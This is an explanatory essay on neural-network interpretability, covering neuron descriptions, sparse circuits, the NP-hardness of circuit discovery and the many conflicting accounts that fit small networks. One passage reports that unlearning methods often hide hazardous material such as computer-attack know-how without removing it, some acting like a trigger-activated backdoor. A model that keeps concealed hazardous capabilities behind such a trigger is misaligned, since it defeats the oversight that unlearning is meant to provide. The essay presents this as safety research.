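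A stricter test of a description is whether it lets someone predict what a unit will do. DeepTech深科技 describes a test on 200 randomly chosen units in which AI agents used a written description of each unit to produce new texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. For the descriptions that the team could evaluate properly, 76% of the texts expected to activate the unit did so strongly, but so did 11% of the similar texts. The descriptions predicted activation much better than guessing, though about a quarter of the texts expected to activate a unit strongly did not.

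Tigges and colleagues ran further tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description of a unit, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire in a passage. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text rather than text on related topics. They also disabled a unit and substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description. Where the unit was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. The team concedes that some units are polysemantic.

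The choice of texts also matters. testingthewaters would like to see the same tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A simple standard for such tests is whether you can predict the model's behavior better from the explanation than from reading the prompt. Descriptions that work only on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situations where people most need them.

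### What a unit adds

All of these tests mainly examine what makes a unit active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap instead studied what a unit contributes to the model's output. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

In the ordinary layers of a language model, each hidden unit has its own fixed list of numbers. The unit multiplies this list by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that each layer can read and passes on to the next. Only the size and sign of what the unit adds can change.

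One unit in a version of Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. The unit looks polysemantic if you consider only what activates it, and an earlier automatic description that covered only this didn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret such additions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John unit passes this test even though it serves two unrelated facts, because it contributes the same thing to both. The lens may also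 miss contributions that no word describes, such as a change that only a later layer can use.

The study bears on Green's assumption that a distributed representation can't have meaningful parts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact was distributed, but those units generally represented concepts related to it. Green's historian could only repeat that his 72 hidden units were a distributed representation, while someone with a network like this could say what many of the units contribute.

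How useful units are depends on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that units detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, units worked about as well as trained methods.

### If every unit had a clear meaning

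Even if researchers found a single clear meaning for every unit in a model, they still might not understand the model, because the hidden units of the exclusive-or and AND networks would have the same meanings though the networks compute different functions. But units with clear meanings could make the interactions much easier to follow, and there is some evidence that they do.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through a model's own units and found that these circuits needed no more units than circuits built from sparse autoencoders needed features. About 100 units were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of units carried out steps such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those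 units changed the answer. This resembles the earlier result from Dallas to Austin, but here the units belonged to the model itself, not to a second network standing in for it.

It is encouraging that a hundred units can account for one grammatical choice, but accounting for everything a model does is a larger task. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its units into groups and sends each token to only a few of the groups. At each step, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 units in the chosen groups and silenced the other 92.2%. This increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

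inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase and measured how many units 23 open models needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number of them:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
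| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of units grew 36-fold. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire's figure left out a group of units that are always on. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active units under Goodfire's rule.

These results bear more on how units interact than on whether single units have clear meanings, which they don't test. A labelling study is still to come. In the largest Gemma model, the 286,000 units needed for one token could form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs presumably don't matter, but someone has to find out which do. Small errors in the labels also add up. If each description were right 95% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, a chain of ten descriptions would be entirely right about 60%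 of the time, and a chain of 100 less than 1% of the time. A network can sometimes tolerate such mistakes, since many units may contribute to the same result, so this is a reason to test whole circuits, not proof that people can't understand them.

Units with clear meanings might even coexist with superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden units of the MLP layers. Linsefors argues that saving space matters much more in the stream, because it carries information between all the layers, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage of one toy model to an accidental mixing of its inputs. The model had appeared to compute in superposition, calculating 100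 simple functions with only 50 units, but its advantage vanished when the experimenters removed the mixing.

If Linsefors is right, the difficulty is in interpreting the connections between units rather than the units themselves. Every message in a crowded stream overlaps slightly with others, as A, B and C did. Suppose 1,000 active units each change what a later unit receives by an unwanted 0.01, in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.3, and if they are all the same, it is 10. A person could know what all 1,001 units mean and still have trouble telling which connections carry a message and which only add noise.

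Units' meanings are also less separate from their interactions than the idea of a dictionary suggests. Tigges and colleagues worked out what a unit does by tracing which earlier units drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping the results into "modes". Most of their units had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One unit that mainly deals with Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, and the surrounding circuit determines which mode is active. DeepTech深科技 reports that Cammarata's team has had AI agents examine as many as 100,000 attribution graphs in a similar way, but adds that how units work together remains largely unsolved.

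Shone and Dunlap give an example of what researchers can already do with this kind of partial knowledge. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget hazardous material, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap compared each unit before and after this treatment and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the material without removing it. Some appear to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when a particular trigger appears.

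## Whether understanding faces limits in principle

Examining the 41 billion pairs of units that might matter for one token in the largest Gemma model would be an enormous job, but better methods and more computers might make it feasible. A shortage of time or money therefore doesn't refute Goldsmith's remark that there is "no principled limit" on understanding the functional properties of networks. Refuting it would require finding a barrier that no improvement in method or amount of effort could remove.

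One possible limit is that some questions about networks are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves this for some basic questions, such as whether a given unit is ever active. The proof assumes that units can store infinitely many values, which makes a network powerful enough to run any computer program. Someone could then build a network in which a certain unit becomes active if and only if a given program accepts some input. A procedure that always gave the right answer about the unit would also give the right answer about the program, and mathematicians have long known that no procedure can do this for every program.

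This result does not apply to real networks, because computers store each activation in a fixed number of bits. If a feed-forward network has 100 inputs of 16 bits each, you could in theory try every input and see how the unit responds. But the number of possible inputs has 482 digits, so nobody could ever finish. If every method that was sure to work took impossibly long, there would still be a barrier to understanding.

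### Circuits that are enough by themselves

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated whether finding circuits faces such a barrier. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network with everything else removed. This requirement may apply to one chosen input or to all possible inputs. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient.

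In Green's five-unit network, two different four-unit circuits are each sufficient to turn the output on when both inputs are on. One leaves out hidden unit D, because the network computes AND without it. The other leaves out input B, because the sum at the output is then 1.07, still above the threshold. Both circuits are minimal, since removing any unit from either one turns the output off.

Only the circuit without B gives the right output for every input. The circuit without D fails when input A is on alone. Someone who tested that circuit only with both inputs on would have missed this failure.

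### Why the search is hard

Each unit in a network can be either in a circuit or out of it, so a network with *n* units has 2ⁿ subsets that could be circuits. A person can check all of them in a five-unit network. A 40-unit network has about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tested a million a second would take about 13 days to check them. With 60 units, it would take about 36,500 years.

A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. There are a vast number of routes between two cities, yet navigation software finds the shortest one almost at once because it can rule out most routes without trying them. The search for circuits probably allows no such shortcut. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several versions of it are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for finding circuits would also provide fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling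 and packing, for which decades of work have found none. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems, but this belief, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven, and the conclusion about circuits depends on it.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, had proved one of these results by turning a puzzle about acquaintances into a search for a circuit. The puzzle gives you a list of who knows whom and asks whether some group of *k* people all know one another. They showed how to build a four-layer network with one unit for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances and two more. It has a sufficient circuit of the following size if, and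 only if, such a group exists:

circuit size = *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2

For a group of ten, the circuit has 57 units: ten for the people, 45 for the pairs they form and the two extra units. A method that could quickly find small circuits in every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

### Which questions are hard

Adolfi and colleagues worked through a long list of questions that researchers ask about circuits. Some of their results from 2025 are:

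| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | Hard | Harder still |
| Change the output by removing a limited number of units | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of units that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Unknown | Unknown |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one unit that it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |
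| Find units that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Fast | Unknown |

The first task is harder when the circuit must match the network on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. To check it on one input, you run the network and the circuit once each and compare the results. But a network with 100 on-off input units has about 10³⁰ possible inputs to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right in tests are often wrong on other inputs.

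The difficulty remains in networks with few layers, such as the four-layer network for the acquaintance puzzle. It also remains when an approximate answer is acceptable. For the three hard tasks in the table, Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee a result at most a fixed number of units larger than the smallest, or one as close to the smallest in percentage terms as the user wants. They also ruled out fast methods that find the smallest in all but a few cases, or with high probability.

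The fast tasks have weaker requirements. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one known unit whose removal would break it, even if many of its other units are superfluous. To find such a circuit for a single input, you can put the units in any order and consider removing them from the front. The output is right with every unit in place and wrong with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more unit must turn a right output into a wrong one. The units left just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit. To find such a point, you can test the network with the first half of the units removed. If the output is still right, the second half contains such a point, and otherwise the first half does. By halving the range each time, you can find one among a million units in about 20 tests.

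One popular program for finding circuits removes components one at a time and leaves each one out if the output hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that programs like this are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. If so, that would help explain why the resulting circuits often include unnecessary parts.

Self-repair, in which a backup takes over when a researcher disables a component, raises the related question of whether the output would stay the same if any few units were removed from a chosen set. This is hard to determine in general, but for a single input the time grows exponentially only with the size of the chosen set. For ten suspected units, there are only 1,024 combinations to try, however large the rest of the network is.

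### Explaining by circuits or by function

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, applied this kind of result to a dispute about how to study minds. Implementationists want to explain behaviour by finding the circuits that produce it, while functionalists want to start from what the system does. Adolfi and van Rooij proved that finding these circuits would remain intractable, even approximately, if researchers had a complete map of the connections and could observe and alter every part. Researchers often assume that lacking such maps and access is the main obstacle, but they already have both for artificial networks.

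This gives functionalists, including Goldsmith, a good reason to prefer explanations that don't require finding a particular circuit. However, questions about function can be just as hard. Units can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a person can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs make a given logical formula true. Deciding whether the network ever outputs 1 then means deciding whether any inputs make the formula true, which is NP-hard, although the question is only about what the network does. In the idealised setting of *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, it is even undecidable whether a system computes a given function to a given accuracy, though the paper also describes some standard systems that people can reverse-engineer.

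The difficulty comes from having to find, or rule out, one case among an astronomical number. The cases may be inputs as well as sets of units, so describing the network at a higher level doesn't necessarily avoid the difficulty.

### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Even unlimited computing power would not reveal how a network works if all the evidence fitted several incompatible accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network to compute exclusive or. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. Of all its possible circuits, 85 computed exclusive or perfectly by themselves.

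Next, Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates. A single unit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. If you count every activation above 0.25 as "true", the unit is an OR gate, but if you count only those above 0.75, it is an AND gate. The researchers accepted any set of interpretations in which each gate's result followed from those of the gates before it. They found an average of 535.8 such sets per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

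Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for computing exclusive or. One combines the results of OR and the opposite of AND, and the other combines "first input only" and "second input only". To test whether certain units carry out a step such as OR, they ran the network on one input, copied those units' activations and inserted them while the network processed another input. If the units do carry out that step, the network's output should match what the algorithm gives when its OR result is replaced in the same way. The experiment that replaced Texas with California in the Dallas prompt worked similarly. Both algorithms passed every test, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network.

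Larger networks had even more interpretations. Starting from circuits, Méloux and colleagues found a median of 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they searched only the last few layers, each with at most three units, and found 3,209 working circuits.

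Green argued that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. The accounts in this experiment are more troubling because they also fit what happens inside the network. For the two algorithms, this includes the results of experiments that change the network's activations.

Still, the 45,543 accounts need not conflict with one another. Green's network has two minimal sufficient circuits when both inputs are on because it can do without B or without D, so it is true of each circuit that it is sufficient. Accounts conflict only when they make incompatible claims about what the full network does, for example if one says that a unit computes OR and another says that it computes AND. Even this conflict may come from forcing three levels of activation into two categories. The unit that goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 is counting how many inputs are on, and we can describe it that way without choosing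 between OR and AND.

Other conflicts may be harder to resolve. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simple explanations would resolve them, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it uses one extra unit. But they also question whether there has to be a single correct account. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and having both doesn't prevent people from understanding how a pendulum moves.

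### Matching any algorithm to a network

Researchers who look for an algorithm in a network need some way to translate activations into the algorithm's steps. They usually allow only linear translations, which take weighted sums of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if you allow any reversible translation, you can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some pattern of activation in each layer.

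Exclusive or is a simple example. One algorithm computes it from OR and AND, and another from "first input only" and "second input only". If the four possible inputs produce four different patterns in a hidden layer, each pattern identifies its input, so you can write a table that translates the patterns into the intermediate results of either algorithm. When a test requires you to change one of these results, the table can specify a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm would give. Both algorithms will pass, but only because the table was written to make them fit.

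Sutter and colleagues found that a computer can learn such translations in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. With a complex enough translation, this algorithm almost perfectly matched even language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

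There were signs that these matches were empty. In a separate experiment, the learned translation did badly on sentences with new names, apparently because it had learned something about particular names. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task, but they aren't completely reliable either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

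The result is a serious objection to any explanation whose only support is that some translation exists. It also leaves a practical difficulty, because nobody has a principled rule for how complex a translation may be. But researchers can require a translation to work on new cases and to be much simpler than the network it supposedly explains. The proof doesn't show that any algorithm would pass those tests.

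### Proofs about the worst case

If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness means that no method is fast for every network, but some networks may still be easy. The proofs use untrained networks that encode puzzles about acquaintances. Training might produce networks whose circuits are much easier to find.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave as they should. That evidence is weak, since poor methods would give the same results even if the circuits were easy to find. Nobody has proved that finding circuits in trained networks is generally hard or generally easy.

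People also solve many NP-hard problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search for a sufficient circuit for a single input can be turned into a search for values that make a logical formula true. Programmers have spent decades improving software for that problem, and the software often works well, though it isn't guaranteed to be fast.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used related software to find circuits with mathematical guarantees. They combined a network and a proposed circuit into one larger network, then used a program to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in a small neighbourhood of some chosen images. They compared this with an ordinary search, which tests the circuit only on sample images. The parts they could remove were single units in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter is a group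 of units that detect the same pattern at different places in an image.

| Task of the network | Removable parts | Circuit size, ordinary search | Circuits that held up | Circuit size, with proof | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
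| Recognising objects and animals | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits did not stay close to the full network throughout the neighbourhood. All the circuits with proofs stayed close, and they were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues also proved that some circuits keep working when the activations outside them vary, which took up to 90 minutes per circuit. In some runs on the digit network, they found circuits that were provably the smallest possible by their standard.

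These results show that an NP-hard problem can be solved for a particular trained network. But the largest network had 72 removable parts, whereas one Gemma model needs about 286,000 units for a single token. The guarantees also cover only inputs close to the chosen images. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to handle larger networks as the software for proving properties of networks improves, but they acknowledge that the method can't yet handle the most advanced ones.

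### Whether an explanation needs the smallest circuit

An explanation can be good even if it includes an unnecessary unit. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with six units to distinguish several standards for explanations. The network's output is on when an odd number of its units are on. Unit 1 copies the second input, units 2 and 3 both copy the first input, units 4 and 5 both compute the exclusive or of the two inputs, and unit 6 is always off. Units 2 and 3 cancel out, as do units 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input.

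| Standard | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing some particular unit breaks it | All six units |
| Removing any single unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Removing any unit or combination of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 |
| No sufficient circuit is smaller | Unit 1 |

All four circuits give the right output for every input, so you could learn from any of them that the network copies its second input. But the smallest circuit might mislead you about how the network does this. Unit 1 is enough by itself, but if you remove unit 2 from the full network, nothing cancels unit 3, and the output is wrong whenever the first input is on. A complete explanation has to mention the cancelling pairs, and the smallest circuit leaves them out.

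Researchers therefore don't always need to solve the hardest version of the problem, but they do need some limit on the circuit's size. A quasi-minimal circuit in a large language model could contain hundreds of thousands of superfluous units, and a list of its units would explain very little.

### Who has to understand

When Goldsmith wrote about "our ability" to understand networks in 1998, this could only mean people's ability. If AI systems now do much of the analysis, they might be able to work out things that no person could.

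The hardness results apply to AI systems too. Adolfi and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that they hold for all methods "involving humans and/or machines". Faster computers would help little. Each extra unit doubles the number of subsets, so a computer a million times faster could search all the subsets of a network only about 20 units larger in the same time. An AI system would do much better if it discovered structure in trained networks that makes circuits easier to find, but such structure may not exist.

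People could still gain a lot from leaving the search to AI, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose an AI system spends a month finding a small circuit that is sufficient for one input. A person can confirm that it is sufficient in moments by running the network and the circuit on that input, without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the circuit. But there is no known quick way to check that no smaller circuit exists, or that this one works for all inputs. People would need a proof of these claims that a simple program could verify, and the proof might be extremely long.

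People can check a circuit without understanding it, so they would also want a summary. If much of a network's knowledge is incompressible, no summary can include it all. A summary could still explain one action, such as why a model ignored an instruction. But a clear, plausible summary can be false, as the natural language autoencoder with 99.3% implausible claims showed. A reader can test a summary by using it to predict what the model will do in new situations or after a specific change to its activations.

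Suppose the summary passes these tests but the reader has to ask the AI every further question. Adolfi and colleagues (2024) mention the idea that an explanation is something people can query efficiently. By that standard, the AI and its summary together could count as an explanation. But it would be odd to say that the reader understands the network if the AI does all the reasoning about new cases. People can leave prediction and control to an AI more easily than a short account of why the network produces its output, because a person has to be able to follow that account.

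### What the theorems mean for Goldsmith

Goldsmith was talking about functional properties such as attractors, while most of the hardness results are about finding small circuits. Plaut and Shallice did not need to find the smallest circuit for any word to explain why damaged reading networks confuse "cat" with both "cot" and "dog". A proof that no faster method of finding circuits exists doesn't weaken their explanation, since such a method would not have improved it much.

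But Goldsmith set no limit on which functional properties people could understand, and some are very hard to establish. Plaut and Shallice could check that a network had an attractor for each of its 40 words. To find out whether it also had attractors that corresponded to no word, they could have tried every starting pattern, but 68 meaning units have about 300 billion billion patterns even if each unit is only on or off. There may be a shortcut for that network. But whether a network's output is ever 1 is clearly a functional property, and for networks in general, even that is NP-hard to determine.

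The experiments by Méloux and colleagues and the proof by Sutter and colleagues are closer to Goldsmith's concerns, because the algorithm a network carries out is a functional property. They show that a network's outputs and some standard experiments on its activations may not be enough to identify this algorithm. They don't rule out a stricter test that could identify it, so for now they show limits only on particular methods.

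Goldsmith was almost certainly wrong if he meant that people can establish every functional property of every network, since this would require P = NP or networks that stay small. But no theorem contradicts him if he meant that people can understand the properties that explain how trained networks usually behave. The theorems also don't support Green's view that the workings of distributed networks are generally unfathomable, because they prove only that some questions are intractable in some networks.
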